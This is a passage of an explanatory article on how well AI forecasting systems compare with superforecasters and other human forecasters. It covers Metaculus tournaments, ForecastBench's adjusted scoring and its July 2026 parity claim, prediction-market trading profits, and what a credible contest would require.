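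Prompt engineering has been less successful. Metaculus tuned a prompt for GPT-4.1 to bring its forecasts closer to the Community Prediction, and the tuned prompt beat the standard one on that measure. But on live questions in fall 2025, the tuned prompt scored lower, averaging 2.76 points to the standard prompt's 4.71.

In the surveys, many other habits look worth copying, such as averaging several forecasts, capping extreme ones and calculating base rates, but the evidence for each is weak. Metaculus analysed answers from the makers of 48 bots in the spring tournament and tested 33 features. Four were statistically significant at the usual threshold, but chance alone would produce one or two, and none remained significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. The strongest correlation with a bot's score was 0.42, for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast.

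Money and time have not mattered much so far. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in spring, and in the fall survey the hours spent on a bot were almost unrelated to its score. Simple mistakes mattered more. One bot lost 80 points by getting the units wrong on a single question and about 150 by missing ten questions. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, another bot's maker lost about $500 in prize money to a bug that affected a rare question format.

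### Why averaging all the bots did worse

Metaculus found that a team of every bot did worse than a team of ten, contrary to what we would expect if averaging cancelled errors. In spring, GreeneiBot2 alone would have scored −4.51 against the Pros. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, with no clear winner among them. Larger teams did worse, until the results levelled off at about 50 bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about as bad as the ten best bots had done in the first match two years earlier.

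Averaging removes only the errors that the bots do not share. Suppose that each bot's forecasts have the same typical squared error, E, and that any two bots' errors have a correlation of r. The average of n bots then has a squared error of

E × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Bots that use similar models and read the same news tend to make the same mistakes. If r is 0.8, combining two bots reduces the error to 0.90 × E, and combining ten reduces it to 0.82 × E. No number of bots could reduce it below 0.80 × E, so ten already achieve nine tenths of the possible gain. This fits the small improvement Metaculus found from combining up to ten bots.

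After that, the result depends on the quality of the extra bots. If adding weaker ones raises the typical squared error by 30%, the error of a team of unlimited size is 0.80 × 1.3 × E, or 1.04 × E, which is worse than one good bot alone. Metaculus combines yes-or-no forecasts by taking the median, which protects a team from a few bad members but not from a mediocre majority. The full spring field also contained many near-copies. Over a third of the 173 bots were Metaculus' own, nearly all with the same prompt, and the eleven running on DeepSeek-R1 often made much the same forecast but were counted separately.

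## ForecastBench and the claim of parity with superforecasters

Only ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2024, compares AI systems with superforecasters, a title the Pros in Metaculus' matches do not hold. In July 2026 the institute announced that the best systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. The superforecasters had last taken part two years earlier, on different questions, so the claim depends on a statistical adjustment as well as on the forecasts.

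### How the benchmark works

Every two weeks, ForecastBench releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from templates and public data, such as conflict records, share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia tables. One question from September 2025 was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later. Entrants forecast each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

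The other half are "market questions", which come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Metaculus is not a market, but ForecastBench treats its crowd forecast as a market price.

Like Metaculus' tournaments, ForecastBench is a live test. It averages the scores for its two types of question separately and gives the two averages equal weight. Of its two main leaderboards, the baseline leaderboard ranks language models with a fixed prompt and no tools, and the tournament leaderboard accepts any system, including ones with scaffolds and web search. A system joins the tournament leaderboard after 50 days. Until then, a preliminary leaderboard shows its results on dataset questions only.

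### The first round, in 2024

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported the only round so far in which people and models answered the same questions. Philip Tetlock and Danny Halawi were coauthors. The team gave 39 superforecasters nine days to answer questions from a set of 200. Each began by answering 20 questions alone, and about halfway through they could see and discuss one another's forecasts. On average, eight superforecasters answered each question. The team also surveyed 500 members of the public, who got about an hour for 20 questions.

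| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Median member of the public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown the market price | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown the price | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The superforecasters did significantly better than everyone else (p < 0.001). Claude tied with the public overall but did worse on market questions, even when it was given the market price. For market questions that were still open, the team scored each forecast by its distance from the latest market price.

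Models did especially badly on questions about two events, such as whether both would happen. The human survey left these out, so the team calculated answers from the superforecasters' separate forecasts, assuming the events were independent. Even with this crude assumption, the superforecasters scored 0.076 on the enlarged set, compared with 0.130 for the best model, GPT-4o.

When the Forecasting Research Institute later posted results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that comparing one model with the median of a crowd was unfair. The objection is reasonable as a point about what the comparison means, but a crowd of models would not have won in 2024. Karger and colleagues had combined three models with three prompts each, and none of the combinations reached the top ten.

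By October 2025 the public had dropped from second place to 22nd. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported scores of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. They extended the trend in a straight line and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In March 2026 the institute projected parity for May 2027, but four months later it announced that models had likely reached it.

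### How the comparison crosses two years

The superforecasters' score went from 0.096 to 0.081 without any new forecasts from them. Part of the reason is that more of their questions had resolved, and part is that the institute had stopped using plain Brier scores. Those would be useless for comparing GPT-4.5 with the superforecasters, since the two had answered different questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out the replacement, which for each question is

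adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

A forecaster therefore loses less for a bad score on a hard question and gains less for a good score on an easy one.

On the tournament leaderboard's market questions, a question's difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data and code, gives the figures needed to follow the calculation for the superforecasters and for a system from the company Cassi AI, as of August 2026:

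1. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that had resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market price scored 0.1003, so they beat the price by 0.0173.
2. Cassi's system, on its own later questions, beat the price by 0.0220.
3. The market's average score across the whole pool of questions was 0.0769. Subtracting each lead from it gives 0.0596 for the superforecasters and 0.0549 for Cassi.
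4. ForecastBench converts these to a "Brier Index", which is 100 × (1 − √score). The results are 75.6 and 76.6, and higher is now better.

Cassi thus ranks higher because it beat recent markets by slightly more than the superforecasters beat the markets of 2024. The comparison is fair only if the markets were equally hard to beat in both periods. They may have become harder, since prediction markets grew from an obscure hobby into a multi-billion-dollar industry, as Astral Codex Ten notes. If so, the adjustment understates the newer systems' skill. It would overstate their skill if a larger share of the recent questions came from markets with little trading, which are easier to beat.

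Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from all the entrants' scores. It models each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect, and fits both to the data. Suppose the superforecasters beat an old model by 0.03 in 2024, and a new model beats that old model by 0.04 on the questions of 2026. The method would put the new model 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters, although the two never answered the same questions.

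In practice the chain has several links, because the models being tested change over time. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, and Bastani and colleagues wrote that the comparison was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". Each link adds error. If each has an independent standard error of 0.005, a chain of four has a standard error of 0.01, as large as the difference in the example.

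The links can also be biased. An old model has less background information about events in 2026 than it had about events in 2024, so it will probably forecast the later ones less accurately. This decline can make the newer questions look harder than they are, which inflates the adjusted scores of newer models. According to Dominus, the institute leaves models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. This limits the bias but makes the chain longer.

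The adjustment also assumes that a hard question raises every forecaster's error by the same amount. Dominus checked this on 423,396 forecasts on market questions and found that when the market's squared error was 0.10 higher, the average entrant's was only about 0.067 higher, so entrants who happened to get hard questions received too much credit. The superforecasters' questions were harder than average for the market, which could have helped them. But when Dominus corrected for how uncertain the prices had been, the superforecasters' lead over the market rose only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The correction can't show whether the market was unlucky on those 57 questions.

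Dominus also summarises simulations by the institute in which the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true skill, compared with 0.64 for unadjusted Brier scores. This is a good reason to prefer the adjusted scores, but it is much weaker evidence about which of two close competitors is ahead.

The published index has already misled people because everyone's score changes with the average difficulty of the question pool. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the average difficulty had risen, although their forecasts and their lead over the market had not changed. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* converted the April figures back to Brier scores of 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI, and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. With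 August's average difficulty, the scores would be 0.060 and 0.079, making the AI's error about a third larger. Only the difference of 0.02 is meaningful, because the scores and their ratio depend on which questions are in the pool.

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds had introduced the index in March in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* and called it strictly proper. A reader pointed out that for a single question it reduces to the absolute error, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute conceded the mistake and said it did not affect the rankings.

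### What copying the market would score

Systems on the tournament leaderboard can see the market price. ForecastBench's prompts include the price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and a system with web access can look up a newer one. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly repeated the prices it was shown. Its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the exact price. The superforecasters had also seen prices, and one of them wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

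Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price on every question. The table shows that score alongside other results on market questions from the same analysis.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, not shown the price (median) | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown in the prompt | 70.9 |
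| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The institute's own models barely beat a forecast of 50% on every question, which scores about 50, when they weren't shown the market price. When they were shown it, they still did worse than they would have by copying it. Three quarters of the entries on the tournament leaderboard scored no better than copying the price would have.

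Cassi scored better than it would have by copying even the newer price, so copying alone does not explain its result. It may still start from the price and adjust it. An earlier Cassi entry was called "ensemble_2_crowdadj", which suggests an adjustment involving the crowd forecast, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* lets entrants keep their code private. Starting from the price isn't cheating, and some of the superforecasters evidently did it. But the score of a system that does this measures how much it improves on a market, not how well it would forecast where no market exists.

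Even the improvement is uncertain. Dominus tested 527 entries against the price on the due date and found that 442 were significantly worse. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the price. Dominus argues that the uncorrected figures are fair for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. That holds for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but not for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for topping the ranking, and the top result in a large field is usually partly due to luck.

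*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint from the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, tests whether forecasts contain information that the market price lacks by measuring how much combining the two improves on the price alone. Across 25 rounds, standalone language models improved the average log score by about 0.001, and the models of 2026 added no more than those of 2024. Superforecasters improved it by about 0.09, equivalent to assigning about 9% more probability to what happened. The superforecaster figure comes from 23 people in one round, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap is large. The comparison mostly concerns models without research tools. Externally submitted systems that search and use tools did somewhat better, though the preprint calls that signal fragile.

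### The July 2026 announcement

The Forecasting Research Institute reported on 16 July that several systems on the tournament leaderboard were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the best of them, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41. Two xAI entries had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had a p-value of 0.14.

Cassi's system works much like the Berkeley scaffold of early 2024, but with far better models. The main difference is that another model examines the reasoning behind the separate forecasts and produces the final one. Cassi told the institute that it had recently improved how the system gathers and organises information.

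On market questions, Cassi ranked above the median superforecaster, which the institute described as a first for any model. An anonymous entry also ranked above that median. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because many concern one-off events with no long data series to consult. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 entries were ahead of them on the preliminary leaderboard by July. FutureSearch (2026), which had been very sceptical of such claims in 2024, advertised that its bot was ahead of the median superforecaster on ForecastBench.

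On market questions, Cassi leads the superforecasters by 0.0047 Brier points, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty. Combining the two intervals that Dominus published gives a 95% range from Cassi being about 0.03 better to about 0.02 worse. A deficit of 0.02 would be as large as the overall gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025, when the institute said the humans were ahead.

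Timing could also account for the lead. The superforecasters worked over nine days, while AI teams received the questions 24 hours before the deadline and could read the latest news. Dominus found that the market price on the due date scored 0.0076 better than the price from ten days earlier, a difference larger than Cassi's lead. The superforecasters could revise their forecasts during the nine days, so their disadvantage would be only part of that difference, but nobody has measured how much.

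The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasts in 2024, that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and that the results could change as more questions resolve. It also wrote that the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

The figures support that cautious wording, if parity means only that the test no longer detects a difference between the two. Early results on this benchmark have also reversed before. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind entries were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but by mid-April three of them had dropped below.

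### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment replied on 24 July. The company sells superforecasts and owns the trademark, so it has an interest in the answer. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, complained that the institute was comparing constantly improving machines with "a frozen human baseline". Hatch added soon afterwards that the newer systems and the superforecasters had no questions in common, which the institute had confirmed to him. He wrote that claims that AI has surpassed superforecasters are "interesting hypotheses" until people and machines answer the same questions at the same time.

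The institute's adjustment addresses part of this problem. If the 2026 questions were merely easier, the market's forecasts would be more accurate too, and Cassi would gain no advantage. The superforecasters' market forecasts aren't out of date either, because ForecastBench compares them with prices from 2024. But the adjustment can't account for any improvement in the superforecasters since then, for example from using AI tools, so the result shows at best parity with the superforecasters of 2024.

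A new system can answer the same questions as the superforecasters only in a backtest. Alur and colleagues ran such a backtest on the 2024 questions, but Metaculus distrusts claims of superforecaster parity that rest on backtests, because they can leak later information to the system.

Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters had worked "largely alone", without the teamwork and regular updating that it considers essential. This overstates their isolation, because Karger and colleagues let them share forecasts and discuss every question for about half the experiment. But Good Judgment normally puts at least 16 people on a question, twice the average in the study, and lets them update their forecasts as news arrives.

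The company's criticism of the questions is partly convincing. It calls the question of whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup a dataset question "in market clothing" because a sports database can settle it, but being able to look up the result afterwards doesn't make it easy to predict. Its stronger point is that such questions are unlike the political and strategic ones its clients ask. It also points out that developers can now study the templates behind the dataset questions and tune their systems to them, whereas the superforecasters saw them for the first time.

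Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that several superforecasters had made similar points. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). Many superforecasters doubted that this would mean much. One observed that with enough systems entering every two weeks, a system would eventually win by chance.

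Good Judgment cited a *Financial Times* backtest on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions as evidence that superforecasters still have an edge. The AI system only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but their Brier score on that one question was less than 0.01 better than that of a market at 92%, and a 100% forecast leaves no room for surprises. Good Judgment's other example, that Metaculus' Pros were beating bots "by a large margin", was out of date once Metaculus published its spring results in September.

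Hatch offered the leading AI companies a direct contest in which both sides would have the same questions, start time, access to information and scoring rules, with enough questions for the result to be meaningful. He named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Microsoft, and described the response up to then as "crickets".

The Forecasting Research Institute has announced another round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions that forecasters answer with a range of values instead of a yes-or-no probability. Good Judgment fears that the round will just "reset the clock" if the superforecasters again give their forecasts only once. The round would still allow a comparison on shared questions, without the adjustment. Two of the companies on Hatch's list, xAI and Google DeepMind, already enter systems in ForecastBench.

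## Tournament wins and trading profits as evidence

On 5 September 2026, a bot won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. By then, the developer of another bot had reportedly made almost $2 million on Kalshi, an exchange where people trade on future events. Contest ranks and trading profits depend on much more than accuracy, but they are easier to understand than ForecastBench's adjusted scores, and leaked answers can't explain them because the outcomes weren't known yet.

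### Bots in the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus holds the cup once a season. Anyone can enter, and the human contestants share about $5,000 in proportion to their points. Recent cups have had 50 to 60 questions, such as whether Thailand would have a military coup before September 2025. The best bot's rank rose from 25th to first in about 15 months.

| Cup | Best bot's rank | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in June 2025 | 25th | Metaculus |
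| Summer 2025 | 8th of 549 | Mantic |
| Fall 2025 (ended January 2026) | 4th of about 500 | Mantic |
| Spring 2026 | 3rd | Preseen |
| Summer 2026 | 1st | Jeffrey Liang |

The systems in the table come from different makers, so it doesn't show one system improving. PredictionDesk's *An AI just beat 99% of human traders* was about the fourth-place finish of Mantic, a London start-up, but nobody trades on Metaculus and most of the contestants are amateurs. In spring 2026, people still took the top two places.

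Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath in Texas, built the bot that won in summer 2026. He says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. According to Hindustan Times, he beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Humans came third and fourth, and FutureSearch's bot came fifth. The newspaper doesn't name the bot that came second. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces a leaderboard from 20 August, with a bot called laertes in first place, Cassi's bot in fourth and Mantic's in fifth. Cassi's bot, Mantic's or both must have dropped out of the top five in the final fortnight, because only three bots finished there and two of them were Liang's and FutureSearch's.

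In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning that cup, according to Astral Codex Ten. One result doesn't show that 15% was too low, but the forecasters had underestimated bots a year earlier. They had expected the best bot to score 40% of the top humans' average, and Mantic's scored over 80%.

### What the cup's scoring rewards

Contestants earn points for accuracy, but also for answering more questions, answering them earlier and updating more often. A forecaster who averages ten points per question gains 100 points by answering ten more questions. On 20 August, only 128 points separated first place from fifth.

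Quick updates matter because Metaculus averages the score over the whole life of a question. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event happens at the end. A person starts at 55% and a bot at 50%. On day 50, news makes the event almost certain. The bot moves to 95% the same day, but the person is busy and doesn't do so until day 60. The person gains 4.8 points on the bot from the better early forecast but loses 5.5 points in those ten days, so the bot finishes slightly ahead.

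De Neufville, who works with Preseen, gives examples of how thoroughly a bot can research a question. For one cup question, Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's PDFs. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. This kind of research is useful to anyone who needs hundreds of forecasts kept up to date, but it doesn't show that the bot would forecast better than a skilled person who had just read the same documents. Metaculus' separate contest between bots and Pros comes closer to testing that. The Pros won it in spring 2026, though by too little to rule out chance.

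The size of the field also makes the ranks look more impressive than they are, because many contestants answer only a few questions and their totals stay low however good their forecasts are. Mantic came eighth of 549 in one tournament, five places behind the Community Prediction.

### How much of a rank is luck

If 50 equally skilled people enter a contest, luck decides who wins. If that luck is normally distributed, the winner will typically finish more than two standard deviations above the group's average, or about three with 500 people.

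Metaculus found that in the spring 2026 bot tournament, which had 297 questions, the top ten bots' average scores per question had 95% intervals about 8.5 points wide. If scores varied as much in a cup of 50 questions, luck would give a contestant's total a standard deviation of about 260 points, twice the gap between first and fifth on 20 August. Luck may affect the gap between two contestants less than this, because they answer the same questions and share some of their luck. Averaging each score over time may also reduce some of this variation. Still, the order of the top five is probably weak evidence of who was best.

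The table also shows only the best bot in each cup. If 15 of the 50 serious contestants were bots, and all 50 were equally skilled, a bot would win 30% of the time. The best bot's rank therefore tends to improve when more bots enter, even if none of them gets any better.

Repeated success is more convincing. If 50 regulars were equally good, each would have a 20% chance of a top-ten finish, and one who had already finished in the top ten once would have a 4% chance of doing so in both of the next two cups. Mantic's bot did this after finishing eighth in summer 2025, and it was fifth shortly before the end of the summer 2026 cup. Preseen was less consistent. It took third place in spring but had a bot in 40th place in July.

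Bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August. One contestant's luck affects that count less than it affects who wins. It is fair to conclude that the best bots are now competitive with the best regular contestants. De Neufville is connected to a company that did well, but he describes the cups as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

### The $35 that became $1.94 million

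A Kalshi contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents implies a chance of about 40%. Someone who buys at that price when the true chance is 50% can expect a profit of 25%, before fees.

One of Preseen's developers reports turning $35 into $1.94 million this way in seven months. Hindustan Times called it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history but didn't say who made the comparison or whether it was in dollars or percentages. Astral Codex Ten heard a figure of $2 million from the founder and believed him. Neither outlet published the trades, so although the profit may well be real, outsiders can't check how he made it.

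The money grew about 55,000-fold, or almost 16 doublings. If every price on an exchange were fair, no strategy could give a trader more than a 1-in-55,000 chance of doing this. But if enough customers repeatedly staked everything, one of them could do it by luck. The trader's record would practically rule out luck if it showed thousands of small, unrelated bets rather than 16 all-or-nothing ones.

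Skill is the more likely explanation, but it may not be superhuman skill at forecasting. Astral Codex Ten points out that a good human trader might need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to work out what to bet. The trader can then put in only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. A bot can do the same work on hundreds of markets a week. If each good bet earns $25 on average, a trader who makes ten a week earns $250 and a bot that makes 300 earns $7,500, even if the bot's forecasts are no more accurate.

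The developer's account fits this explanation. When asked whether he could multiply his money by as much again, he said no. He explained that Kalshi had a limited amount of easy money, his AI had already taken it, and people with similar AIs were beginning to compete with him. To take easy money, an AI only has to forecast better than the people who set the wrong prices, and they may not be good forecasters.

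People without such a bot also make large profits. Logan Sudeith, a 25-year-old former risk analyst, told Michigan Public (2026) that he had made $100,000 in a month. He trades about 100 hours a week, and by his own account one of his best bets, on *Time*'s person of the year, earned him $40,236.

Reports of big winners leave out nearly everyone else. A study mentioned in CBS News' *Betting companies cap winners, reward losers* found that the top 1% of traders on Polymarket take more than three quarters of all gains. Bots also lose money. Free Systems' *Can AI Reason About Politics?* mentions one that reportedly lost $100,000. The article's author also had a trading agent, which kept confusing settled events with pending ones. Some winners may have inside information. Fortune (2026) describes an anonymous Polymarket trader whose $400,000 gain from betting on the downfall of Venezuelan leader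 Nicolás Maduro raised suspicions of insider trading.

### FutureSearch's portfolio

FutureSearch's reported profit is much smaller, but the company has published more about its method. Hindustan Times reported that the company's Kalshi portfolio had gained 6% since June on an initial $100,000, and described this as an achievement "in the real world". The portfolio may not have involved real money. In February, FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* (2026) described a simulated $100,000 Kalshi portfolio and stated that "No real trades are placed." The company may have started trading with real money by June, but the newspaper's report doesn't establish whether it had.

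In the February simulation, the program scanned about 3,500 events on Kalshi and dropped those on which other traders probably had an advantage, such as sports, cryptocurrency and anything insiders might know in advance. It researched 153 of the remaining markets, at about 60 cents each, and took the median of three forecasts from Gemini and Claude models. It then picked 24 markets where its forecast differed enough from the price to suggest a good return.

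Only about half the $100,000 could be invested, because too few contracts were on offer at acceptable prices. The largest gap between the program's forecast and the market price was on whether SpaceX would launch more than 12 rockets in February. The forecast was 45% and the price implied 6%, but only $60 worth of contracts was available. FutureSearch found that only 31 of 55 Polymarket questions it had forecast had enough contracts on offer to be worth trading. A market's price can be badly wrong because hardly anyone trades in it, so beating that price is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems and earns very little.

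If the June portfolio resembled the February one, a 6% gain could easily be luck. If Kalshi's prices were exactly right and the 24 outcomes were independent, the February portfolio would typically have gained or lost about $15,000 by the time all the events had resolved, well over twice the reported $6,000. The real uncertainty was greater because some positions overlapped. Four of them, with nearly a third of the invested money, were mostly bets that Jasmine Crockett would beat James Talarico for the Democratic nomination for US Senate in Texas.

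### Comparing forecasts with market prices

Comparing forecasts directly with market prices removes the effect of stake size and lets researchers include every question, not only the winning bets. The test is harder when the market is more accurate. According to Fortune, a working paper found that Kalshi's errors in predicting inflation and unemployment were almost the same as those of the Bloomberg consensus, which summarises economists' forecasts. Kalshi claims in its own study that its average error on inflation was 40% smaller than the consensus, but the company has an interest in that result.

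Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, tested 23 language models on 1,367 Kalshi events, of which 76% were about sport. All the models received the same news articles and the current market prices. Besides calculating Brier scores, the team worked out what would have happened if someone had bet $1 in every market on whichever side looked like better value according to the model's forecast. These are the results for the market and five of the models:

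| Forecaster | Brier score | Money back per $1 bet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.94 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.90 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | $0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.88 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | $0.81 |

GPT-5 had a slightly better Brier score than the market, though the difference was well within the margin of error. Its bets lost 6 cents on the dollar. Betting on the market's probabilities lost 10 cents, so trading costs and the betting rule may explain part of GPT-5's loss. Claude's forecasts were less accurate than Grok's, but its bets lost less money.

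A forecaster can make a profit with inaccurate probabilities because the betting rule depends only on whether a forecast is above or below the market price. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and the event has a 60% chance. One forecaster says 58% and another says 95%. Both buy the contract and can expect to make 20%. But the first has an expected Brier score of 0.24 and the second has one of 0.36, far worse than the market's 0.25. Probabilities like the second forecaster's would be useless for deciding how much insurance to buy.

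GPT-5's near-tie with the market is less impressive than it looks, because it had seen the prices and could have stayed close to them. Yang and colleagues also left out forecasts made within three hours of an event's resolution, when the market was more accurate than the models. They reasoned that these forecasts mostly test access to breaking news, and every model had the same access. Several leading models beat the market when forecasting well in advance. These models were from 2025, and later ones may do better.

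### Whether AI forecasts improve the price

A system that is less accurate than the market can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. Alur and colleagues tested this with their Bridgewater system on a set of 1,610 forecasts, where the system had scored 0.126 and the market 0.111 (lower is better). The weighted average of forecast and price that scored best put about a third of the weight on the system and two thirds on the price. It scored 0.106, better than either alone.

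If w is the system's weight, A its Brier score, M the market's score, and D the average squared difference between the forecasts and the prices, then

score of the average = w × A + (1 − w) × M − w(1 − w) × D

The last term is the benefit of disagreement. With a weight of one third, the first two terms add up to 0.116, so disagreement must have subtracted about 0.010. That implies a D of about 0.044, or a typical difference of 21 percentage points between forecast and price. If the system had copied the price, D would have been zero and averaging would not have helped.

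The improvement over the price alone is about 0.005. Halawi and colleagues had found a gain of 0.003 with their 2024 system, while the Vaticinus preprint later found almost none for models that mostly lacked research tools. Bridgewater's result also comes from a backtest, where a leaked answer could improve the forecast because the market price would not reflect it. When Alur and colleagues replaced their ForecastBench forecasts with 50% wherever their leak detector had raised at least five flags, the score worsened by only 0.0007. But the detector had missed nine of 25 leaks in a sample that people checked by hand, so the check is only partly reassuring.

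On the 76 easier questions from ForecastBench, averaging the system's forecasts with the market price worsened its score from 0.075 to 0.079. This may be because the system had already used the price. The version with access to market prices also scored 0.075, while the version without access scored 0.085.

Alur and colleagues also ran a live test in August 2025, with market prices hidden from the system. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system's Brier score was 0.100 and the market's was 0.111 (lower is better), a difference too small to mean much on so few questions. On 1,750 forecasts for markets that were still open, the average squared difference from the price was 0.052. If those prices were exactly right, the system's expected Brier score would be worse than the market's by the same amount. It could match the market on those questions only if many of the prices were substantially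 wrong.

The one-third weight means that most of a trader's apparent advantage may be the bot's error. If a contract costs 50 cents and Bridgewater's system forecasts 70%, the best-scoring average of the two is about 57%, so the advantage is 7 points instead of 20. FutureSearch's simulation counted the whole difference between forecast and price as its advantage. But FutureSearch's program had already looked up prediction market odds, so its forecasts may need a smaller correction.

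## What a credible demonstration of superiority would require

To show that bots forecast better than skilled people, a contest has to include enough questions that luck can't decide it and rule out other explanations for a bot's success, but no contest so far has done both. For example, a bot can win a cup by answering more questions than its rivals, or make money by finding prices that nobody has bothered to correct.

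### The rules of the contest

The organiser should record every forecast before anyone knows the outcome, so that the answer cannot leak into it. Search filters and stated training cutoffs have failed to prevent such leaks in backtests.

Both sides should answer the same questions at the same time, with access to the same information. Otherwise one side may get easier questions or later news. Cassi's system outranked superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions, but the two sides answered none of the same questions. If a bot reads 500 public web pages and a person reads ten, that advantage is fair, because both could have read them. But Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Mantic gives its bot obscure datasets from behind paywalls. If such a bot beat people who couldn't see the data, the data alone might explain the win.

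The bots should not see the human forecasts, because a bot that copies the crowd's forecasts will match its accuracy. Hiding them on one website isn't enough if another site has a market on the same event, so Metaculus favours questions that don't appear elsewhere.

Someone with no stake in the result should choose the questions, because a developer could pick subjects that suit its own bot. Even a neutral organiser can end up with a narrow set. Paleka and colleagues point out that 3,220 of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions in one count came from a single database of armed conflicts. Metaculus isn't perfectly neutral, since it pays the Pros and enters its own bots, although none of those bots finished in the top ten in spring 2026.

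The same neutral party should decide the outcomes, because a single mistake can matter in a close match. Suppose the Pros give an event a 1% chance, the bots give it 2%, and the organiser wrongly records that it happened. The bots gain 69 head-to-head points on that question. Over 99 questions, that gain raises their average by 0.7 points, more than the Pros' lead in summer 2026.

The organiser should also choose a proper scoring rule and publish the analysis plan before the contest starts. Metaculus warns that once results are known, someone can usually find a scoring method that favours the side they prefer. Even proper rules reward different skills. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about coin-toss events and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% on the rest has a Brier score of 0.125. Another who always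 says 5% for the rare events but improves their Brier score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10 overall and wins, though people who care about rare disasters might prefer the first forecaster. The plan should also name the statistical test. When Metaculus analysed the same early results with two standard methods in September 2024, eight bots were significantly worse than the Pros by one method and nine by the other.

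A credible comparison would apply the same statistical adjustments to the AI's forecasts and the humans', as FiveThirtyNine's results show. According to Metaculus, the bot's Brier score on its 177 test questions was 0.0999 before Platt scaling and 0.0934 afterwards, while the human crowd scored 0.0952 without scaling. The bot trailed by 0.0047 until its developers adjusted its forecasts, and then led by 0.0018. If scaling had helped the crowd even a third as much as it helped the bot, the crowd would have stayed ahead.

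A credible demonstration would also define which humans the AI is compared with. The title of the 2024 study of 12 chatbots referred to "human crowd accuracy", but co-author Philip Tetlock described that crowd in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI predict the future* as "educated, reasonably numerate adults", not the elite.

Finally, the organiser should report every entry. If someone tosses each of 100 fair coins five times, about three will land heads every time, and anyone shown only those three would think they were biased. A developer who enters 20 versions of a bot and announces only the best one misleads readers in much the same way. Some contestants also take big risks on purpose. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who tried to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each answer as accurate as possible.

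### How many questions it would take

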